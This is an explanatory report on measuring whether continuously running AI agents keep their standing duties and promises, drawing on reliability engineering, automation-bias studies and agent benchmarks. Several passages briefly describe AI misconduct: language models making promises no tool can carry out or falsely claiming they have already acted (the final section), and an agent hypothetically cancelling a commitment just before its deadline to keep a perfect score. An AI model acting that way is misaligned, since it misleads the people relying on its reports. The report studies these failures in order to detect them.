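# Measuring attendance and follow-through in continuously running AI agents

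## What a continuously running agent owes, and how work goes missing

A continuously running AI agent is an AI system that has an ongoing duty for days or months, such as checking a mailbox, sending a daily report or watching for an event. It consists of a language model, which reads text and selects the next action, and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and controls when it runs. An evaluator wants to know whether the agent is still doing its duty, which is hard to tell because the typical failure is an action that never happens.

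Continuously running agents have ongoing duties, but most of them run for only seconds or minutes at a time and stay off in between. *Long-running agents*, Cloudflare's documentation for its agent-building platform, describes an agent as something that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". The agent keeps its state in a database. After about two minutes without work, it hibernates and uses no computing power until a trigger wakes it. The trigger may be a clock time, an incoming email, a web request, a user connecting or a call from another agent. Cloudflare gives the example of a project manager agent that lasts as long as the project, checks deadlines at 09:00 each day and updates progress every 30 minutes. Cloudflare estimates that if 10,000 agents are each active one per cent of the time, about 100 are running at any moment.

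OpenClaw is another such system. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the name for a generation of agents with a lasting workspace of files, browsers, logs and reusable procedures.

Continuously running agents differ from ordinary ones in what they carry over from one run to the next. Developers usually build and test agents as episodic systems, which take a task, act on it and reset. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state from before the current task, whether or not it runs every second. That state includes memories, lists of open commitments and the conditions under which the agent should act unprompted. A promise the agent made on Monday is therefore still part of its state on Thursday, provided that the harness stored it.

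### The mailbox agent

Suppose a small company uses an agent for customer support. The agent checks the support mailbox every 15 minutes, sends the staff a digest at 08:00, and watches a supplier's web page for a price change. On Monday it told a customer with a missing parcel that it would report back by Thursday.

| Duty | What sets it off | Times due in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Check the mailbox | The clock, every 15 minutes | 2,880 (96 a day) |
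| Send the digest | The clock, at 08:00 | 30 |
| Report a price change | A change on the supplier's page | Unknown in advance |
| Report back to the customer | The agent's own message on Monday | 1 |

Work can go missing here in at least three ways.

A silent drop is an omission that raises no error and that the agent does not report. Suppose the developer kept the 15-minute timer in the program's working memory. Cloudflare says such timers do not survive hibernation or a restart, whereas schedules in the database do. At 03:00 on Tuesday the company installs a new version of the code, the platform restarts the agent, and the timer is lost. The agent still responds when somebody opens a chat with it. The digest has a stored schedule, so it goes out at 08:00, but it lists no new messages, as it would after a quiet night. The error log stays empty because the runs that the timer should have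 triggered never start.

Some silent drops happen because a developer applies a sensible rule where it doesn't fit. For chats that break off mid-answer, Cloudflare suggests that developers check how old the interrupted turn is. If it is older than a few minutes, they may save the partial answer and skip the automatic continuation, to avoid surprising the user with a stale reply. A developer who copied that rule into the mailbox agent would leave some customers without a reply.

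Quiet degradation is a gradual fall in the quality, coverage or timeliness of work that the agent still delivers. In the first week, the digest lists every unresolved complaint and its age. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and Cloudflare warns that a three-month conversation will exceed that limit unless the developer manages the history, so the harness condenses old material. By the eighth week, after several rounds of condensing, the digest covers only complaints from the past two days. It still arrives at 08:00 and reads well. Staff who compared it with the previous day's digest would see nothing wrong, because that one had the same gap.

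The third failure is an abandoned commitment, a promise that the agent neither keeps nor withdraws. Suppose the agent asked the warehouse about the missing parcel on Monday and the warehouse never answered. If only the warehouse's answer can wake the agent to follow up, nothing will wake it on Thursday. Cloudflare's sample code for slow outside jobs has the same problem. The agent starts the job, stores its number and hibernates until the other service calls back, with no backup timer in case the call never comes. A separate daily deadline check would have to catch the stalled job. The sample is a short illustration and not a fair basis for judging the platform, but it shows how easy it is to write code this way.

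Work can also go missing through the agent's memory. Ding and colleagues point out that a condensed record can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on tests of overall recall. "Customer asked about a missing parcel; agent is looking into it" is a fair summary of Monday's exchange, but it leaves out Thursday, the date the agent needs for its follow-up.

### Attendance and follow-through

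Two ratios help to keep these failures apart. They are working definitions, and an evaluator has to settle the details for each duty.

**Attendance** = due occasions on which the agent ran and did the check or action the occasion called for ÷ all due occasions.

**Follow-through** = accepted obligations that the agent carried to a verified outcome within their time window ÷ all accepted obligations whose window has closed.

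An obligation here is a single, checkable duty that specifies who owes what to whom, on what condition, and within what time window. An outcome is verified if evidence other than the agent's own statement supports it. Follow-through excludes obligations whose window is still open, because otherwise the figure would fall whenever the agent took on new work. A run does not by itself count as attendance. For example, an agent that wakes at 14:30, finds a login page instead of the mailbox, and stops has not attended.

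An agent can do well on one ratio and badly on the other. Suppose one agent makes all 2,880 mailbox checks in a month and reads and politely acknowledges every message, but promises 40 customers an answer and delivers only 22 of them on time. Its attendance at the mailbox is 100% and its follow-through is 55%. A second agent is off from midnight to 06:00 every night because it has used up its daily budget. It misses 24 of the 96 daily checks, so its attendance is 75%, but it may still keep every promise it makes. The 40 customers would much prefer the second agent, but someone who writes at 00:10 about a fraudulent order would not, because that agent is off until 06:00.

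Attendance also needs a separate figure for each duty. If the evaluator pooled the mailbox checks, the digests and the one promise from the table into 2,911 items, breaking the promise would lower the score only from 100% to 99.97%. The most frequent duty would dominate the score. In this example, that duty is the mailbox check, where a single miss matters least because another check follows 15 minutes later.

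### Why ordinary benchmarks miss these failures

A benchmark normally starts the agent, gives it one task and scores the result when the agent stops. Because the evaluator triggers the run, the agent is always present, so the benchmark can't measure attendance. The test also ends too soon to show whether the agent keeps a promise to do something on Thursday, or whether its performance declines over eight weeks.

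The test procedure behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a careful example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, places an agent in a task environment, lets it work up to a limit on time and text, and runs each task six times independently. Reviewers then check the runs for cheating. When the infrastructure breaks, which METR says is common, the staff restart the runs. That is the right policy for measuring what a model can do. But when the infrastructure under the mailbox agent breaks, customers wait, whether or not the model could have answered them.

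Some newer evaluations come closer. Zhang and colleagues describe a move from grading answers to grading "task closure", meaning whether the system reached the intended final state. Such a grader would check the outbox for the digest instead of accepting the agent's word that it was sent. This covers part of follow-through, but leaves open who woke the agent and by what time the final state had to hold. Ding and colleagues, who coded 435 works on persistent agents, found that the literature focuses more on storing and retrieving state than on governing it or recovering from errors in it. They propose a pilot protocol that scores how an agent changes and repairs its records as events arrive.

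METR's headline measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent has a given chance of success. It is easy to mistake for a measure of the agent's endurance. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. METR had marked any figure above 16 hours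 from its earlier set as unreliable.

METR states that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act on its own, so a horizon of a working week does not mean that an agent can hold a duty for a week. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could share them out. By that rule, a month of checking the mailbox is a task of a few minutes done 2,880 times. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can do Thursday's checks on Monday, and each check depends on what earlier ones left open. Still, the difficulty of a standing duty lies mostly in the repetition and the waiting, which the time horizon does not measure.

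The success rates differ as well. An agent that handled 80% of its mailbox checks would miss about 19 a day. At 99.9%, it would miss about three a month, and if the misses were independent, its chance of a month with no misses would be 0.999^2,880, or roughly 6%. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success because estimating one accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

It is doubtful that failures are independent. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failures at the mailbox will probably cluster too, because an expired password makes every check fail until somebody renews it. Three misses in a month might be three separate 15-minute gaps or one 45-minute gap, and the monthly attendance figure would be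 the same.

### Safety, liveness and deadlines

The distinction between a program's safety and liveness properties explains why missing work is hard to prove. A safety property holds if something bad never happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Leslie Lamport, 1977) introduced the distinction, and *Defining Liveness* (Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, 1985) made it exact.

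They treat a complete history of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of histories that satisfy it.

- P is a safety property if every history outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch, whatever it contains, has some continuation that puts the whole history in P.

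Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the agent sends this customer exactly one report" combines the safety property "it never sends two" with the liveness property "it eventually sends one".

"The agent never sends the customer list to an outsider" is a safety property. One such message in the outbox proves a violation, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. "The agent will report back to the customer" is a liveness property. It sets no deadline, so an agent that hasn't reported yet could still do so later, and no finite log can prove a violation. An evaluator who goes strictly by the log can therefore mark the promise only as kept or pending.

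A deadline changes this. The promise "The agent will report back by 17:00 on Thursday" is broken at 17:00 if the agent has sent no report. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the promise has become a safety property, so a finite record can refute it. The record must be complete and have reliable times. If the agent can also reach customers by telephone, an empty outbox doesn't show that it failed to report. The deadline also makes the verdict cruder, because a report sent at 17:04 and one that never comes both count as failures. An evaluator should therefore record the eventual outcome as well as the verdict.

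Software often leaves the deadline out. In Cloudflare's project manager example, each task's due date is optional. The daily check looks for overdue tasks, but a task without a due date can never become overdue, so it can stay "in progress" for as long as the agent exists.

Follow-through is harder to measure for the supplier's page than for the promise. "Tell the purchasing staff if the price changes" sets no time limit, so the company has to choose one, say an hour from the change. The agent's own log isn't enough to check whether it met that limit, because the log looks the same whether the agent missed a change or the price stayed the same. The evaluator needs a separate, timestamped record of the price to know that a report was due.

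## Why missed actions are noticed less often than wrong ones

If the mailbox agent quotes a customer the wrong refund, the message stays in the outbox and the customer will probably complain. If the agent never replies, there is no message in the outbox to check, and the customer may shop elsewhere next time. Engineers and psychologists studied missed actions in people for decades before anyone had AI agents to evaluate. Writers on the subject often merge three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that missed actions are more frequent than wrong ones, that they are harder to detect, and that people judge them less harshly.

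### Omission and commission errors

Dividing errors into omissions and commissions is standard in human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people will make errors that matter to a system such as a power plant. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out this division in a 1980 draft of their handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They define an error as an action outside the limits that the system tolerates, without implying blame, and sort errors into five categories.

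| Category | Example from the mailbox agent | How an evaluator should count it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | It never reports back to the customer | Omission |
| Commission | It reports on the wrong parcel | Commission |
| Extraneous act | It sends the supplier a complaint nobody asked for | Commission |
| Sequential error | It closes the case before the warehouse has answered | Commission |
| Time error | It reports back on Friday instead of Thursday | Omission if late, commission if too early |

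The last row departs from the handbook. Swain and Guttmann count every category except the first as a form of commission, which makes a late report a commission error. For a duty with a deadline, it is more useful to call a late report an omission, because the customer had no report at 17:00 on Thursday. This choice changes the totals, so figures from studies with different conventions are not directly comparable.

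An analyst can list in advance what an operator has to do, but not every harmful thing the operator might do in addition. The NRC handbook calls this limitation the weak link in human reliability analysis. Omissions are easier to check for in this respect. With a complete list of its agent's duties, the company can find each omission by looking for unticked items, but it could not use a list to foresee that the agent might write to the supplier's lawyers.

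Swain and Guttmann also warn against equating an error with its consequences. If the agent misses the 03:15 mailbox check and the 03:30 check picks up the same messages, they would call the miss a recovered error. The miss should still count against attendance because the same fault could last until morning next time.

### How frequent omissions are

The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), divides a planned action into four stages: forming the plan, storing the intention until the right moment, carrying out the steps, and checking progress. An omission can begin at any stage. The mailbox agent's promise could fail at the same four points: the agent doesn't treat "by Thursday" as a commitment, the harness drops the date when it condenses the context, Thursday's run ends before the agent reaches the promise, or the agent overlooks the missed promise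 when it reviews its open cases.

Reason expects omissions to be the most frequent type of error because there are so many places to fail, and he states that they are. The counting argument is weak by itself, because a wrong action can also begin with a bad plan, a garbled memory or a slip of the hand.

Observations are stronger evidence, and several come from medicine. *Using league tables to reduce missed dose medication* (Cottney, 2026) reports that omitted doses made up 37% of all errors that observers saw on medication rounds at an NHS trust in East London. *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn et al., 2003) compared the records of adults in 12 metropolitan areas with 439 indicators of good care and found that patients had received 54.9% of the recommended care. Failures to give recommended care were far more common than unnecessary and potentially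 harmful care (46.3% against 11.3%).

In *Sins of Omission* (2005), Rodney Hayward and colleagues had physicians read the full records of 621 patients in the US Veterans Affairs health system and describe any problem they saw. The physicians described an average of 4.7 errors per patient, and 95.7% of those were cases of too little care.

The 37% and 95.7% figures differ partly because the two settings offer different opportunities for error. A nurse on a medication round has a fixed set of doses to give and can get each one wrong or leave it out. A physician reading two years of records can think of almost any number of tests that somebody might have ordered. The same problem arises with agents. Suppose the mailbox agent misses 1% of its 2,880 monthly checks and gets 1% of 300 replies wrong. An evaluator would count about 29 omissions and three commission errors, although the agent is equally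 reliable at both tasks. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator divides each count by the number of opportunities for that kind of error.

Some steps are much easier to omit than others, and Reason (2002) argued in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders* that an analyst can identify them in advance from their characteristics. Tim Albert, who summarised the work in the same issue of the journal, describes a test in which 95 people rated 15 possible omissions in photocopying. The most common was leaving the last original in the machine, as Reason had predicted. Psychologists call this a postcompletion error, because the person has already achieved the main goal of getting the copies, and nothing left in the task prompts another step. Ratings can only cover omissions that people remember noticing, so the test is better evidence of how the omissions rank than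 of how often they occur.

The mailbox agent has steps like this. When it finds the missing parcel on Wednesday, the search is complete, but it still has to message the customer. Reason adds that people who return to a task after an interruption may think they were further along than they were, and so skip a step. An agent that hibernates between runs is interrupted after every run. Language models may not skip the same steps as people, but final notifications are a sensible place to look first.

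### Why omissions are hard to detect

Omissions are hard to detect because they leave no trace and because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own checks. When the aid gives no warning, people assume that nothing has happened.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events. The experimenters told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the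 gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, although the instruments showed that a response was due. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups saw the same events on the same instruments, so the difference comes from the aid. Naive trust doesn't explain it, since the students with the aid thought it announced only 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

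Students still did better overall with the aid, averaging 88.7 correct responses across all 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. Omissions were not the more frequent error in this experiment. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time.

A later study, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, shows the same pattern in medicine. Its 120 participants worked through prescribing scenarios, some with a computer system that warned of problems. They missed a problem in 49.1% of scenarios without the system and in 8.3% when it gave correct warnings. When the system failed to warn them, they missed a problem in 77.8% of scenarios, considerably more often than with no system.

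At the company with the mailbox agent, the 08:00 digest serves as the aid. Before the company had the agent, somebody opened the mailbox every morning and would have caught the message that the agent silently dropped. Now the staff read the digest instead, and when it lists no new messages they have no reason to look further. The effect may well be larger than in the laboratory, because the students were told to watch their instruments throughout a session of about an hour, while the staff have other work to do.

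Adding a second person did not significantly reduce missed events when Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In the pairs, the second student helped to monitor the instruments while doing arithmetic problems. Skitka also varied the training and whether the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction from the aid. Participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events on average, and neither the training nor the prompt made a significant difference. Training about automation bias did reduce the number of wrong instructions that people followed, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Because scores varied widely, the study could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the second person, but it doesn't support the idea that two reviewers reading the same digest will catch what one would miss.

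People also overestimate how carefully they check. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots later wrote on a questionnaire that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Shutting down the engine was a wrong action rather than a missed one, but the mismatch between what the pilots did and what they wrote is a reason to watch how reviewers work instead of asking them.

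Incident reports are a poor substitute for checking. Albert summarises a study in which 315 health professionals read short descriptions of errors and rated how likely they were to report each one. They were more willing to report when somebody had broken a protocol and the outcome was bad. A missed check that did no harm would seldom appear in incident reports.

Missed actions are hard to detect mainly when nobody has written down what was due. If the evaluator has a list of duties and deadlines, a short program can check the outbox and report any digest that wasn't sent. Finding a wrong figure in a digest takes much longer, because somebody has to read the digest and look up the figure.

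### Why inaction attracts less blame

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron documented it in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). In one of their stories, a tennis player knows a particular salad dressing will make his opponent ill. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it. Many participants judged the recommendation worse, even though the player wanted the same result in both endings.

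In everyday life, people have reasons to judge inaction leniently. Someone who did nothing may not have known that anything was wrong, and an action is usually better evidence of intent. These reasons matter little when the question is whether an agent carried out a duty it had accepted. Inaction is also not reliably less harmful than a wrong action. Cottney cites a National Patient Safety Agency investigation, which found that in less than three years 27 people in England and Wales died and 68 suffered severe harm after a missed dose of medication.

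Language models show a related preference for inaction in their own decisions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested models on 13 pairs of short moral dilemmas and found a stronger omission bias than in people. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 218 pairs. The two versions in each pair describe the same situation with different defaults. In one pair, the reader owes money to a relative. In the first version, the question is whether to start the repayment. In the second, the bank transfer is already scheduled for tomorrow, and the question is whether to cancel it. A model that consistently favors either repaying or keeping the money should give opposite answers to the two questions. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen inaction twice, leaving the debt unpaid in the first version and letting it be paid in the second. The omission bias rate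 is the share of pairs that a model answers in this way.

Among eight models, the rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Five other models scored between 6% and 25%, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. In each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. A model with a low rate could still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite bias, answering "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs.

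Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of changing the prompt. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Instruction to the model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Give a tentative answer, then argue the opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
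| Give a tentative answer, then imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Asking for a tentative answer early made the bias worse. Reasoning before any answer reduced it, but some of the reduction came from models switching to "yes" both times. Stating a principle first raised the rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 49% to 90%, an exception that doesn't show in the averages.

The 30% average comes from dilemmas that Lee and colleagues selected because five simulated moral philosophers disagreed on them, so it is not a general rate of omission bias. In a random sample from the wider pool, the average was 17%. The inactive answer is also always "no", so a model that leans towards that word would look biased towards inaction. And the models were choosing what to do, not judging what another agent failed to do. The results justify testing a grader for the bias, but they don't show that every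 grader has it.

### What graders need in order to judge inaction

Evaluators often have a person or a second language model grade an agent's log. If they ask the grader "Did the agent do anything wrong?", the grader will search the log for bad actions and overlook a reply the agent failed to send.

An evaluator can avoid much of this by giving the grader one obligation at a time, with its deadline, and asking for evidence that the agent met it. For example, the grader can check an instruction such as "Find the message that told this customer about the parcel before 17:00 on Thursday." If it can't find one, it should conclude by default that the agent didn't send it. Finding harmful extra actions still requires an open-ended reading of the log, because nobody can list them beforehand, so it makes sense to use separate passes for the two tasks.

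The grader should see the raw record before the agent's digest or any automatic alerts, because people who rely on an aid miss what it doesn't flag. A model grader should look for evidence before giving a verdict. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that having the model commit to an answer early and then criticise it is risky, although they studied moral dilemmas rather than grading.

An evaluator can test whether a grader is lenient toward inaction by comparing its ratings of paired logs with the same outcome. In one log, the agent tells a customer that a fraudulent order is genuine, and the order ships. In the other, the agent never answers the customer's warning about the order, and it ships. If the grader consistently rates the second case as less serious, the evaluator can set the severity of each missed duty in advance, according to its consequences.

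A grader primed to look for omissions will reward agents that send needless messages unless it has separate verdicts for "nothing was due" and "something was due and the agent did not do it". The mailbox agent, for example, is right to leave a phishing email unanswered, and right to wait when the warehouse has until noon to reply.

### Prohibitions and requirements in long conversations

Some research on language models applies the words "omission" and "commission" to instructions instead of errors, which makes its findings easy to misread. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models. In that study, an "omission constraint" is an instruction to leave something out, such as "never use bullet points", so a model that breaks it makes a commission error. A "commission constraint" is an instruction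 to include something, so a model that breaks it makes an omission error. The models increasingly did what the rules forbade and went on doing what the rules required, which is nearly the reverse of what the title could suggest, that agents gradually forget their duties.

In each trial, a model helped debug a web application in a scripted conversation. At the second turn (a turn is one message and its reply), it read a policy file with eight rules. Three rules required the model to begin each reply with a status label, end it with an audit mark, and include an incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At a turn between 5 and 25, the model had to write a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the reply against all eight rules. The figures below come from conversations with no extra material added,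 with 30 trials for each Mistral and Qwen figure and about 30 for each Gemma figure.

| Turn | Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | Mistral Large 3: incident number | Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | Qwen 3.5: audit mark | Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 60% | 47% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 100% | 37% | 23% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 100% | 27% | 40% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 100% | 10% | 33% | 100% |

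The Mistral columns show this most clearly. Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while every reply contained the incident number. The wider pattern is less clear. Gamage gives results for individual rules for only four of the 12 models, and one of those, Gemma, broke none of the rules in these conversations. Most of the decline was in compliance with the bullet-point ban. Mistral also used more code blocks as conversations grew longer, but the other three prohibitions mostly held. Models also failed to meet requirements. Qwen left out the audit mark in more than half of its replies at every depth, and Nemotron 120B met all three requirements less often at turn 5 than at turn 25.

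All eight rules concern formatting. Models tend to use bullet points in technical summaries, so the ban on them works against a strong habit. Gamage argues that bans on revealing passwords have the same structure, but does not test any. A model may treat a rule about passwords differently from one about punctuation.

For a standing duty, the more important limit is that every reply reminds the model of its requirements. Once the model has included the incident number in four replies, it reads those replies before writing the fifth and can copy the pattern. Gamage acknowledges that this may account for some of the persistence and that the experiment cannot separate it from other causes. The agent has no earlier example of keeping its promise to report back on Thursday, and nothing in Wednesday's messages calls for the report. The script also prompted the model at every turn, whereas a continuously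 running agent may have to start the action itself after days of unrelated work. A score of 100% on the incident number is therefore very weak evidence about whether the customer will hear from the agent on Thursday.

The daily digest is a closer match if the harness shows the agent its previous digests. The agent can then copy the layout each morning and keep it intact for months, so a correct heading and a familiar format would be poor evidence that it has read the mailbox. In the Mistral trials, a monitor that checked only for the incident number would have recorded perfect compliance at turn 25, when four in five replies broke the rule on bullet points.

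## Turning a standing duty into a list of things due

An evaluator needs a list of what was due to count omissions. The company's instruction to the mailbox agent might be, "Check the support mailbox every 15 minutes, send the staff a digest at 08:00, and tell purchasing if the supplier changes a price." This instruction has no dates, sets no limit on how late a digest may be, and doesn't include the promises the agent will make to customers. The evaluator therefore lists each scheduled occasion, writes a rule with a time limit for each duty triggered by an event, adds the agent's promises, and then updates the list for anything cancelled, rescheduled or waived.

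A developer can stop wrong actions without such a list by putting a gate in front of the agent's tools, a program that inspects each tool call and may refuse it. But a gate cannot prevent missed actions. Huang (2026) points out in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* that no gate can enforce a rule such as "perform a diagnostic after every repair", because refusing calls cannot make an action happen.

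### Schedules

"Every 15 minutes" is a rule, and the evaluator needs a list of the separate occasions it produces. Chopra and Singh (2015) call the rule a schema and each occasion an instance in *Cupid*, a language for tracking commitments in a database. In one of their examples, a merchant's standing offer creates a new commitment every time a customer pays, and each commitment needs its own delivery.

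The mailbox rule likewise creates 96 obligations a day, each with its own window. The agent can run the 03:15 check until 03:30, when the next one is due. Without separate windows, an agent that ran 96 checks between 09:00 and 10:00 and then stopped would score 100% for the day.

The list also needs a time zone. Where clocks go forward in spring, one day has 23 hours and only 92 checks. An evaluator who always divides by 96 will count four false misses that day.

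### Duties that depend on an event

The duty to watch the supplier's page has the form "if p happens, do q within d". Here p is a price change, q is a message to purchasing, and d is the hour that the company has chosen as its limit. Metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events and the time between them, expresses this as:

□(p → ◇≤d q)

The box means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with its subscript means "at some moment within the next d time units". *Bounded Response*, a reusable pattern for writing requirements, gives the example of a machine that must inform its user within 11 time units of suspecting a malfunction. The time limit makes such a rule a safety property.

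Read literally, the formula lets one action count as a response to several events. If the price changes at 10:00 and again at 10:40, a message at 10:50 satisfies the formula for both changes, even if it mentions only the earlier one. To prevent this, the evaluator can give each change an identifier that the message has to match. Chopra and Singh do the same for payments, with every delivery carrying the number of the payment it belongs to.

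The formula also assumes that d is a fixed number, but for promises it can vary. "By Thursday at 17:00" allows three days if the agent says it on Monday and one day if it says it on Wednesday. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of connected vehicles, handles varying deadlines by calculating the exact deadline when a request is made and storing it with the request. Finding a miss then only requires comparing two times. The mailbox list should likewise store "Thursday 17:00" rather than "in three days".

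### Promises as commitments

Whenever the agent promises a customer something, it adds an item to its own list of things due. Researchers on multi-agent systems have treated such promises as structured data since the 1990s. Building on that work, *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) represents a commitment as a six-part tuple, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩.

| Part | Meaning | Monday's promise about the parcel |
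|---|---|---|
| x | Debtor, who owes the action | The mailbox agent |
| y | Creditor, to whom it is owed | The customer |
| φ | Condition that must hold first | None |
| α | Action | Report what happened to the parcel |
| ρ | Release, which ends the commitment | The customer says she no longer needs the report |
| δ | Window | Until Thursday at 17:00 |

An earlier version, in Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999), has four parts: the debtor, the creditor, the outcome, and the group whose rules apply to both parties. Singh leaves out time for simplicity, so this version can't show when a commitment has failed. Fornara and Colombetti's *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (2002) attaches a time interval to the promised action. The commitment becomes fulfilled if the debtor performs it within the interval, and violated if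 the interval ends first.

A commitment's life cycle begins before the promise. A customer who writes "call me by noon" creates only a precommitment, because nobody can directly commit somebody else. It becomes a commitment when the agent accepts, and it lapses if the agent declines or a time-out passes. A promise such as "I'll refund you once the parcel is back" stays conditional until the parcel arrives. The promise then becomes active, and the evaluator should expect a refund only from that point.

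The theories differ on who may end a commitment. Fornara and Colombetti allow only the creditor to cancel it. Singh lets the debtor cancel, subject to the group's rules, and distinguishes this from a release by the creditor or the group. *Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics*, by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, treats it as a violation if the debtor cancels after the condition has been met. This last rule is the safest for measuring follow-through, because without it the agent could cancel the parcel report at 16:59 on Thursday and keep a perfect score. The evaluator should still note whether the agent told the customer it was cancelling, since an apology is better for her than hearing nothing.

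When the agent asks the warehouse about the parcel, it creates another commitment, because the warehouse now owes it an answer. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) keeps both commitments on record when one AI agent delegates to another. The delegating agent still owes the result to its own creditor, and it must check the evidence before it closes the delegated task. Under this rule, the list has one row for what the warehouse owes the agent and another for what the agent owes the customer. The customer's row stays on the list even if the warehouse doesn't answer.

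Building the list also requires finding the promises in the agent's messages. *Smart To-Do* (2020) used a trained classifier to find promises in workplace emails. The classifier caught 84% of the sentences that human judges had marked as promises, so a list built with it would omit about one in six.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Tang and colleagues call a promise of later action an empty commitment if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow". The evaluator can detect an empty commitment without waiting for the deadline.

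Their checker starts with a detector, a language model that reads the user's message and the agent's full reply, including tool calls. It extracts each promise of later action, along with who will act, what will trigger the action and which abilities it requires. The detector isn't told which tools the agent has, so that information can't affect what it counts as a promise. The checker then uses fixed rules to compare each promise with the agent's setup.

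| What the promise requires | Tool the agent must call in the same turn | Type of failure if no such tool exists |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at a later time | Scheduler or reminder | Temporal |
| Reacting to an outside event | Scheduler | Temporal |
| Remembering in a later conversation | Memory | Capability |
| Action by another person | Ticket or escalation to staff | Agentive |
| Sending an email, text message or file, or phoning | None in any setup | Capability |

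A promise that the agent could keep is "anchored" if the agent called a suitable tool in the same turn and "unanchored" if it didn't. The rule covers only whether the agent made the call, not whether the call's contents match the promise, so an agent that promises a reminder at nine in the morning and sets one for nine in the evening has still made an anchored promise.

Finally, a language model judge answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether the agent declined the request. A program then assigns one of eight outcomes. Three of these are failures: an empty promise, an unanchored promise, and a false claim that the agent has already acted.

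Tang and colleagues wrote or adapted 293 requests: 93 for reminders and 50 each for monitoring, callbacks, later delivery and remembering something for next time. They tested the requests in five setups. One had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory or a ticket system to the basic tools. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters produced 23,440 responses. The figures below are for a general assistant unless stated otherwise.

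With no tools and no statement of how their runtime worked, the models failed in 45.9% of responses: 37.2% contained empty promises and 8.7% contained false claims. The best model failed in 35.5% of responses and the worst in 59.7%. Without the statement, the failure rate was 14.8% with a scheduler, 23.7% with tickets and 28.8% with memory. Many replies with a scheduler still promised things the scheduler couldn't do, such as sending an email.

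GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4% of responses with no tools and no statement. It usually told the user that it couldn't do what they asked. It also judged every response, including its own, and ran with different settings, so the comparison between 45.9% and 4.4% is not controlled.

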